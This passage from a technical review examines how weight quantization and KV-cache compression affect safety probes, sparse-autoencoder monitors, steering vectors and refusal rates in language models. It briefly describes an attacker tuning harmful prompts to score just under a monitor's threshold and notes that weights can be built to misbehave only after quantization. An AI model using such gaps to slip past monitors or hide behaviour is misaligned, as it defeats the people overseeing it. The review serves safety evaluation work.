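The 840 quantization tests are weaker evidence than 840 independent tests would be, because they cover only seven quantized models and repeat each combination of task, layer and model five times with slightly different training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) repeated Duan's set-up at Qualcomm and obtained results that agree with these. Quantization alone caused no drop in probe performance comparable to that from fine-tuning on refusals. The probes on Qwen2.5-3B degraded more visibly under NF4, mostly in one layer.

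Duan's explanation for the contrast is that quantization is designed to preserve the model's function, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. In 42 of the tests, Duan trained a new probe on the changed model and typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the activations, but in a different direction.

That makes it possible to repair a probe without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This met the study's standard for a repair in all 111 tests that needed one. The standard was lenient, requiring only that the repair recover half the loss or bring AUROC back above 0.70, but the harmfulness and privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original scores.

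Bakker and Louizos avoid the problem by giving the probe the angles between an activation and those of a few hundred fixed example prompts, instead of the activation itself. These angles change less than the activations do when quantization or fine-tuning moves all the activations in a similar way. The method removed most of the damage from NF4 quantization on Qwen2.5-3B. On an unchanged model, it detected harmful replies slightly less well than an ordinary probe (AUROC 0.949 against 0.965).

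### A check for broken probes

*ProbeX* builds on Duan's study and adds formats that serving engines use. Its probes remained intact under FP8 (8-bit floating-point) weights, an FP8 KV cache, AWQ and GPTQ, but plain 4-bit rounding lowered the AUROC of the probe for private information by 0.23 at layer 20. Private information was also the most fragile target in Duan's tests, where the probe lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of all cases, including those with fine-tuning.

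To find such failures, ProbeX compares the probe's weights w with a fresh estimate of the direction that separates the two classes:

1. Run labelled prompts through the quantized model and subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other. This gives a vector d.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between w and d.
3. Divide it by the same similarity in the 16-bit model.

A result near 1 means that the probe still points in the right direction, and a result near 0 means that it no longer separates the two classes on average. The gap between the classes' average scores is the dot product w·d, so both classes get the same average score when w and d are at right angles.

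The check separated the broken probes from the working ones perfectly in 53 cases. But ProbeX's developer got the idea for it from those same cases, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. It also saves less work than it appears to. It needs no new labels, but it needs the old labelled prompts, and an operator who has those could measure the probe's AUROC on them directly.

### Danger words before the reply

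Some studies refit their detector on each quantized model. They can show whether the information is still in the activations, but not whether a probe trained on the original model can still detect it. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) also refits its detector on each model, but without training a classifier. It takes the residual stream at the last prompt token and uses the Jacobian lens to turn each layer's vector into a ranking of words. The lens estimates how a change in that layer would affect the model's final output, averaged over 100 sample texts, so the top words are those the model is most disposed to output later.

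For each layer, they counted how many of the top 100 tokens were on a fixed list of 170 safety words about refusal, risk and illegality. Their SafetyAUC is the AUROC of this count for distinguishing 313 forbidden requests (the positive cases) from 320 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. They calculated a second score the same way, using 47 words that express willingness to comply.

With 8-bit weights, SafetyAUC changed by at most 0.011 in each of the six models. The table shows five of them at 16 bits and in NF4. The sixth is a version of Qwen3-4B whose makers removed the refusal direction.

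| Model | SafetyAUC | Compliance score | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 0.838 → 0.850 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

Only the smallest model clearly lost some of its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In the three ordinary Qwen models, words of compliance became relatively more common on forbidden requests, which Prosvirnin and colleagues call the main vulnerability of quantized models. Their own behavioural test doesn't support that claim, because none of the three gave more harmful replies in NF4.

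SafetyAUC may measure whether a model is about to refuse as well as whether it recognises danger. The list includes refusal words, so a model that recognises a harmful request but isn't about to refuse it could get a low count. This might be why the model without a refusal direction scores so low.

### Steering vectors and individual features

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, so it depends on the same kind of direction that a linear probe reads. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, calculated steering vectors for sentiment and reasoning length separately at each precision, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosine similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4. The lowest value corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees.

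A direction can survive quantization even when the model gets much worse. Mistral-7B quantized to NF4 solved 36.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with no steering applied, down from 54.5%. A probe that still works therefore does not show that quantization left the rest of the model unharmed.

Bhandari and Wade didn't apply the 16-bit vectors to the quantized models. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, ran this test on two models with about 2 billion parameters, using a method that reduces toxicity by steering different tokens in different directions. In the NF4 models, steering fitted at full precision did not leave significantly more toxicity than steering refitted on the quantized models.

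Monitors that depend on single features of a sparse autoencoder are more vulnerable to quantization. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied the same autoencoder to Gemma-2-2B before and after plain rounding of the model's weights. A feature counted as surviving if its values after rounding had a correlation above 0.9 with its original values on the same 500,000 tokens.

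| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original even though nearly a fifth of its features had degraded, so an operator who checks only perplexity could miss the degradation. At 6 bits, most of the features that failed the test still had a correlation above 0.5, so their signal was weakened but not lost.

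This result is compatible with those for linear probes, although it looks worse. Duan's autoencoder study used only plain rounding, the one method that also broke a probe in ProbeX's tests. Stronger features were also much more likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. A linear probe combines thousands of numbers and can tolerate errors in many of them. The LMSM detectors described earlier use 15 features each, so an operator who quantizes the model should check each one separately.

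### Strict thresholds and deliberate attacks

AUROC summarises a probe's performance over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. On a large service, that threshold must be strict, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ten million harmless prompts a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

Duan's study of frozen probes indicates that detection at a strict threshold can drop substantially while AUROC changes little. Across all the updates, including fine-tuning, the harmfulness probe's AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. Duan doesn't give the second figure for quantization separately. In Khatri's tests, which used easier tasks and no quantized weights, the equivalent share changed by no more than 0.34 points.

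None of the test sets is large enough for stricter thresholds. Most of Duan's probes were tested on about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one or two false alarms. A probe that raised none on 150 prompts could still have a true rate as high as 2%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

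These experiments also don't include an attacker who adapts prompts to the probe. Such an attacker would look for harmful requests that score just below the threshold, where small numerical changes matter most. If the monitor blocked one, the attacker could resend it in a different batch. Khatri's rate of one changed verdict in 1,300 suggests that this would seldom work for an ordinary prompt, but nobody has measured the rate for prompts deliberately written to score near the threshold.

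## Experiments on refusal after weight quantization

Most probes keep working on a quantized model, but a model can represent that a request is harmful and still answer it. The two most detailed studies of whether 4-bit models refuse less often than their originals seem to conflict. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found quantized models whose refusal rates were up to 68 percentage points lower. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that quantization made one model easier to push into harmful replies and another more reluctant. Both studies tested 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B, with opposite results.

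### Rounding to sixteen levels

Quantization software usually gives each small group of weights, often 64, its own scale instead of using one per row, so an unusually large weight makes rounding less accurate only within its group. If the 16 levels in a group are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 is rounded to 0.2, an error of −0.037.

For each weight, the file stores a 4-bit number identifying which level to use. It also stores the step size and the lowest level of each group. At 16 bits each, these add 32 bits per group, so "4-bit" weights in groups of 64 take 4.5 bits each. Groups of 32 are more accurate but take 5 bits per weight.

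Nearly every weight has a rounding error, which is at most half a step. In the 3-billion-parameter models that Kaya quantized this way, the norm of the error in a typical matrix was about 9% of the norm of the matrix. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, which makes the steps 17 times smaller.

AWQ and GPTQ, the two most common alternatives to plain rounding, first run the model on some sample text, called calibration text.

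tianpan.co's *The Quantization Quality Cliff* (2026) explains that AWQ scales up the most important weights, those that multiply large activations, before rounding them. The model divides by the same factor elsewhere, so the scaling cancels. With a factor of 2, the weight of 0.237 becomes 0.474 and rounds to 0.5, which is 0.25 after dividing by 2. The error shrinks from 0.037 to 0.013. This works as long as the scaled weights don't widen the group's range much.

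GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to make up for earlier errors. Suppose two weights, 0.24 and 0.33, multiply inputs that are nearly always equal, so that only the sum of the weights, 0.57, matters. Rounding each to one decimal place gives 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.2, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.4. The sum is then 0.6, which is closer to 0.57.

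GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an engine that many people use to run models on their own computers. Its quantization formats range from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, and the number after the Q is the nominal number of bits per weight. Many of these formats use more bits for some matrices than for others, so Q4_K_M took 5.00 bits per weight in Kaya's tests. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format with unevenly spaced levels, and it takes 4.25 bits per weight.

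These methods all leave errors of a similar size but with different patterns. Kaya flattened each error matrix into a vector and found that GPTQ's errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those of plain rounding, while MXFP4's had about 0.1. Two 4-bit copies of the same model made with different methods therefore differ from the original in largely unrelated ways.

### Stable quality and fewer refusals

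Kadadekar tested the common shortcut of checking that a quantized model's answers are still good and assuming that its refusals have held up too. The audit covers 51 builds, where a build is one model in one format. The builds comprise six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in up to seven GGUF precisions each, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds. Each build answered 735 prompts that measured quality and 468 that measured safety.

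Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition. The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
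| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in this table. Two others, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. Refusals changed much less in the GGUF builds. According to an automated judge, they changed by at most 2.7 points in any build from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, by 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and by 16.4 at Q2_K. The largest changes for AWQ and GPTQ were 56.8 and 51.4 points.

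The judge's figures and those in the table measure refusal differently, and the table's figures appear to come from matching refusal phrases. The two methods differ by 65 points for one build of Mistral-7B. If the judge's labels show no change above 8.2 points at Q3_K_S, then the Llama-3.2-1B build in that format wouldn't have met the 10-point rule under those labels. Both methods show the largest losses in refusal. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Its labels did not change the category of any dangerous build.

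Rounding the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model shouldn't raise its quality score by 8 points, so the increases in quality suggest that something besides the weights changed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other software. If the 16-bit baselines also ran in llama.cpp, a difference in how the programs format a conversation could have both raised the quality score and lowered the refusal rate. The effect could be large because models learn to refuse in one particular chat format.

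Kadadekar also checked whether some other quality measure could replace a safety test. None could, because in all 36 combinations of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

The wording of the refusals was a better warning sign. Builds that refused less often also opened their remaining refusals in more varied ways. An index built from four such features flagged all nine hidden dangers, along with a tenth build that had narrowly missed the quality limit, and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds it scored. But Kadadekar fitted the index to these same builds. Calculating it also requires the model's replies to harmful prompts, and collecting those is most of the work of testing refusal directly.

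### Labels that change by chance

Comparing refusals before and after quantization is difficult because some replies change for reasons unrelated to safety. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four unquantized models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the model refused in some runs and complied in others.

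Kaya measured this effect and designed the study around it. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya ran them at temperature zero, apart from some sampled runs for comparison, and wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. (The plan was in a private repository, not a public registry.) There were two tests:

- In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continues from there. The opening comes from a copy of the same model without its refusal direction. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so this is where damage should be easiest to detect.
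- In the free start, the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and begins the reply itself.

As a control, Kaya ran the same tests on 8-bit builds, which predict text almost as well as the originals. In the forced-start test, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the 8-bit replies matched the original model's word for word. An automated judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. But about as many replies became harmless as became harmful, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points for any model. Running the original weights a second time gave identical text, so the runtime added no noise. As with changes of batch size, the likely cause of the differences is a near tie between tokens early in the reply.

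At 4 bits, the label changed for 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of prompts. Ordinary sampling can change the label about as often. Between two runs of the unquantized models at a temperature of 0.7, the label differed for 15.1% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% with Llama-3.2-3B.

So the number of changed labels says little about safety, and what matters is whether more of them change in one direction than in the other. This also determines how many prompts a test needs. If labels change on a share c of n prompts, and each change is equally likely to go either way, then chance alone will keep the net shift within about

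1.96 × √(c/n)

in 95% of tests. With c = 18% and Kaya's 562 prompts, this is 3.5 points. With 100 prompts it would be 8.3 points, and narrowing it to 2 points would take about 1,700 prompts.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table shows how much the rate of harmful or compliant replies changed from the original model to its 4-bit version with plain rounding. Positive numbers mean the 4-bit version behaved less safely.

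| Test | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) | Qwen3-4B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these six changes stand out from chance after correction for multiple tests, the +6.2 and the −10.3.

When given a compliant opening, the original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit build for 24.2%, according to an automated judge. Kaya also labelled a sample of the replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them, and found a much larger shift of 19.4 points. The judge had missed many harmful replies, flagging 21.1% of this model's replies compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Replies stopped at 128 tokens, and many ended just as the model began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the judge often did not.

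The figure of 19.4 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge saw no harm in either reply for 393 requests, and Kaya labelled only 25 of those pairs, so each labelled pair counts for about 16 requests in the estimate. The direction of the shift is better established than its size. Among the pairs where the judge labelled the two replies differently, Kaya found 34 in which only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful and nine in which only the original model's reply was. The shift also depends on the opening. With the generic "Sure, here is", it was 4.3 points and no longer significant after correction.

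Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits. When Kaya tested harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, the 4-bit build refused 15.2% of them, up from 9.5% for the original. Refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The 4-bit build seems to have become more sensitive to the jailbreak style, not better at recognising harm.

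### Matched perturbations

Neither result shows that quantization as such is responsible. Perhaps any disturbance of that size would make Llama-3.2-3B more cautious and Qwen2.5-3B easier to push. Kaya tested this by disturbing the weights just as much in patterns that no quantizer would produce. A group of four weights shows the idea, with levels 0.1 apart:

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
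|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.48 |
| Rounding error | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Quantized: original plus error | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mirror: original minus error | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Shuffled: same errors in another order | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.21 | 0.46 |

For each of the two models, Kaya built one mirror version, three shuffled versions, and three versions that replaced the errors with random noise of the same size. Two more versions used the real error, one at half strength and one at double strength.

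| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| The real error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Shuffled or random, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

The shuffled and random versions of the rounding error shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. The real error had a consistent effect that grew with its strength, and reversing the error reversed the estimated shift. Kaya concludes that the direction of the shift comes from the specific rounding error and not from a general tendency of the model.

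The evidence for this is good for Qwen2.5-3B and somewhat weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither mirror's shift is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the real build's shift. Llama's three shuffled versions also lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half the real build's effect, while the three with random noise raised it by an average of 2.5. Six draws are too few to tell whether shuffling and random noise actually differ in their effects.

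The half-strength version of Llama-3.2-3B is directly relevant to Kadadekar's warning about quality checks. Its perplexity on the original model's harmless replies rose by about 0.5%, which a developer would probably ignore, yet its jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.8 percentage points. Conversely, MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than plain rounding did but left its behaviour in the forced start unchanged.

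### The refusal direction in quantized models

If refusal depends on a direction in activation space, a developer might hope to avoid this testing by checking whether that direction is still there after quantization.

Quantization largely preserved the refusal direction, even in a build that refused far less often, so checking the direction didn't reveal the loss of refusals. Kadadekar calculated the direction in the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and in their 16-bit originals. The cosine similarity between each build and its original was above 0.97, including for the build that had lost 68 points of refusals. Chhabra and Khalili, whose work Kaya reviews, found values above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ builds.

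Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors but ignores their lengths. Suppose that the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts are 10 units apart in the original model and 6 units apart in the quantized one, in the same direction. The cosine similarity between the two differences is 1, although the gap is 40% smaller in the quantized model. Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether the later layers still turn that difference into a refusal.

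Kaya measured the missing quantity, how far each prompt's activation lies along the original refusal direction, but it didn't reliably track compliance. Under the forced start, two versions of Qwen2.5-3B moved in the expected directions, the 4-bit build 0.80 units away from refusal and the mirror version 0.13 towards it. But a version with random noise moved 0.66 units away and the MXFP4 build moved 0.61, and neither became more compliant. On the jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build moved further, 1.42 units, but its behaviour didn't change. For Llama-3.2-3B, the measure correlated modestly with compliance across 14 builds, but the least compliant build had moved in the wrong direction.

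Kadadekar tried other internal measures, but they worked no better. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, which might help explain why refusal is vulnerable. But the ratio was about the same in dangerous and harmless builds, so it can't be used to tell them apart. For now, the only reliable way to test whether a quantized model still refuses is to give it harmful requests.

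### Why the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B

The table compares the results for this model. A fall in refusals is bad for safety, while a fall in compliance is good.

| Format | Change in refusals, Kadadekar | Change in compliance with jailbreaks, Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 4-bit rounding | Not tested | −10.3 |
| AWQ | −22.7 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | −20.9 | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | At most 2.7 either way | +2.5 |

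The studies agree about Q4_K_M, since Kaya's +2.5 could be due to chance. They disagree about AWQ and GPTQ, for several possible reasons.

Kadadekar and Kaya used different prompts. Kadadekar's changes in refusals are all multiples of 1/220, which would fit a combined set of the 100 plainly harmful requests and 120 jailbreaks from his study of speculative decoding. Kaya's free-start test uses only jailbreaks, written in a style collected from real users. Kaya also gave Llama-3.2-3B the 562 plain requests with no opening supplied. The original model complied with 6.4% of them and the build with plain rounding complied with 4.4%, so plain requests alone don't produce a collapse. But Kaya didn't run the AWQ and GPTQ builds on them.

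The builds also differ, even when they share a name. Kadadekar used the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ packages, and Kaya used the versions in mlx-lm, a package for Apple computers. Different calibration text or settings produce different rounding errors. If Kaya is right that refusal depends on the specific error, two AWQ builds of the same model can behave differently.

The studies also define failure differently. Kadadekar counts refusals, while Kaya uses a judge to assess whether the reply delivers what the user wanted. A rambling or confused reply is neither a refusal nor useful help, so it would lower Kadadekar's refusal rate without raising Kaya's compliance rate. Judges can also misclassify broken text as compliance. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. By the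 paper's own measure of repetition, 42% of the 4-bit replies were incoherent. These shares add up to 119.6%, so the judge must have counted at least 19.6% of the replies as fulfilling the request even though they were repetitive loops.

Kaya fed the same tokens to both engines, which rules out differences in chat formatting, and found no significant difference between the engines for the unquantized models. Kadadekar's comparison may include such differences, so Kaya's numbers are the better estimate of how rounding affects Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's may be closer to what happens when someone downloads a 4-bit build and runs it in whatever software supports it. His finding that AWQ and GPTQ builds can lose many refusals matters either way, but it doesn't establish that the rounding caused all of the loss.

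### Other audits and larger models

The most extensive test of AWQ had more reassuring results. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) collected about 322,000 replies from nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures. AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before quantization, was the clear exception, with its rate rising from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mostly affected consistency. At a temperature of 1.0, the rate at which decisions flipped reached 53.0%, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Combining quantization with a higher temperature generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

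Agnihotri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 300 harmful requests. It fulfilled 14.7% of them at 16 bits, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding. The AWQ and plain rounding results differ from the 16-bit result by 11 and 13 requests. If a tenth of the labels changed between builds, chance could produce a shift of 3.6 points, or about 11 requests, so this is weak evidence that AWQ is safer than plain rounding. In a separate test, willingness to help with deception changed more, rising from 42.7% to 53.7% with plain rounding.

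Earlier audits also differ on which method is best. Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized variants of four models, and according to Kaya, no method was consistently the safest.

A study of sixteen models by Wu and colleagues, which Kaya also reviews, may explain why quantization affects some models more than others. They found that it shrinks the margin by which a model's top choice leads the alternative. A model that refuses by a wide margin can lose some of it and still refuse, but one that refuses by a narrow margin may not. This fits the result for SmolLM3-3B. It is also compatible with Kaya's finding, if the margins determine how many replies can change and the specific rounding error determines which way most of them change.

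Some evidence suggests that the same inputs are fragile across quantization methods. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When one method caused large errors on a text, the other usually did too, with an average correlation of 0.82. However, they measured how well the models predicted web text, not whether the models refused requests.

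Most of the detailed measurements of refusal come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but companies serve much larger ones. Larger models tolerate more error, and Kharinaev and colleagues found that they behaved more consistently across quantization methods. Kadadekar warns against applying his results to models with 13 or 70 billion parameters. The measurements also cover few languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that it deteriorated most outside English. An operator who tests refusals only in English could therefore miss the largest declines in safety.

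### Protecting refusals during quantization

The simplest remedy is to use more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant shift after correction, and neither did the two Q4_K_M builds. For a model with 8 billion parameters, going from 4.5 to 8.5 bits per weight increases storage from 4.5 to 8.5 gigabytes and almost doubles the data read for each token during decoding. A few extra bits in the wrong place may not be enough, since using smaller groups or giving some matrices 6 bits did not remove the shift in Qwen2.5-3B.

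Al Hakim and colleagues spend the extra bits on the weights that matter most for safety. For every weight, they calculate

score = I_safe − β·I_general.

I_safe is the average squared gradient of the model's loss on a set of harmful requests. It is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect how the model handles those requests. I_general is the same quantity for ordinary instructions, and β sets the balance between the two. A similar score covers fairness. The weights with the highest combined scores stay at 16 bits, and the rest are reduced to 4. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits would raise the average from 4 to only 4.12 bits, plus the storage needed to record their positions.

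They report that this reduces the damage to both safety and fairness without retraining. This fits Kaya's results. If the shift grows roughly in proportion to the error, removing the error from the most influential weights should shrink the shift in whichever direction it goes. But nobody seems to have tried the method on a build like Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B, which refuses too much.

Other methods build safety into the quantization process. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety term to the objective the quantizer minimises, and *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantization with another round of safety alignment.

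A developer can also repair a model after quantizing it. The best-known method is Q-resafe, from *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, it patches the quantized model using direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies where one is marked as better. The patched models reportedly became as safe as the originals, with little loss of usefulness. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes moving the quantized weights back into a region of weight space associated with safe behaviour.

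Any repaired model is a new build and needs its own tests. These should include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. They should also compare the build with its original on the same prompts, and with an 8-bit build as a control, so that a developer doesn't mistake ordinary label changes for damage or for a successful repair. Someone can also construct weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization.

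### Models released at 4 bits

Some developers release their models in 4-bit form themselves. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models, which store most of their weights in MXFP4. If the developer runs its safety tests on the released weights, the tested model is the same as the served one. The model may still refuse less than a 16-bit version would have, but the tests would measure that lower refusal rate.

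Developers usually prepare such models with quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt to the errors. However, Al Hakim and colleagues conclude from earlier work that this method tends to weaken safety, while the results for rounding a finished model are mixed. Further training can erode safety even when the data is harmless. The order of the steps therefore matters. Developers who do the safety training with the rounding in place, or at least test the model afterwards, can catch a loss of safety that they might never look for if they quantized a finished model.

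Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested models of this kind. Kaya's MXFP4 models are weak evidence about them, because Kaya converted finished 16-bit models without any further training. One converted model, Qwen2.5-3B, failed to stop after its reply and wrote the user's next message in 10.5% of responses to harmless prompts.

The advantage also lasts only as long as the operator serves the released weights unchanged. If the operator fine-tunes the model at 16 bits and then quantizes it, the quantization creates new rounding errors, and the developer's safety tests no longer apply to the model users get.

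## Experiments on refusal with a compressed KV cache

An operator can change how often a model refuses without altering its released weights, by changing the settings of its KV cache. For Llama-3.1-8B, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 13.1 gigabytes of cache, nearly as much memory as the weights. Operators can shrink the cache by quantization or eviction, both of which lose information, unlike prefix caching. Quantization keeps every token but stores its keys and values in fewer bits, so the model works from a slightly inaccurate version of the whole conversation. Eviction keeps the exact keys and values of some tokens and deletes the rest. Quantizing this cache to 4 bits or evicting three quarters of its tokens reduces it to about 3.3 gigabytes.

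### Refusals at lower cache precision

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Most prompts were harmful requests or tests of instruction following, and some were safe requests that sound dangerous. The weights stayed at 16 bits. In most experiments, software rounded each token's keys and values, then converted them back to 16 bits before the attention computation. The models ran at temperature zero, and the WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as refusal or compliance.

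The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. The table shows this share for 520 harmful requests. The last column gives perplexity on ordinary text with a 4-bit cache, as a multiple of its value at 16 bits.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6,900× |
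| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 1.03× |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 1.03× |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 1.09× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 1.12× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 1.02× |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 1.10× |

The number of bits a model needs to keep its refusals varies widely. Qwen-2.5-7B fails at 6 bits and below, while Gemma-2-9B keeps nearly all its refusals until the cache is compressed to 2 bits. Larger models keep more of their refusals at 4 bits, but not at 2.

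Xu and colleagues conclude that cache quantization can destroy refusals without a noticeable rise in perplexity. Their main example is Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03. Qwen-2.5-7B is a poor example because its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits, which any quality check would have caught.

But the 15.2% includes only changes from refusal to compliance. At 16 bits Mistral refused 328 of the 520 requests, and at 4 bits it complied with 50 of those. It still refused 322 requests at 4 bits, so about 44 others must have changed from compliance to refusal. The overall refusal rate fell by 1.2 points, from 63.1% to 61.9%. With 94 changed labels among 520 prompts, chance alone could shift the rate by up to 3.7 points. Mistral's result therefore looks like the two-way label changes that Kaya found in 8-bit models. Telling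 Mistral in a system prompt to refuse harmful requests cut the share of refusals that switched to compliance from 15.2% to 0.6%, which suggests that many of its refusals had been borderline.

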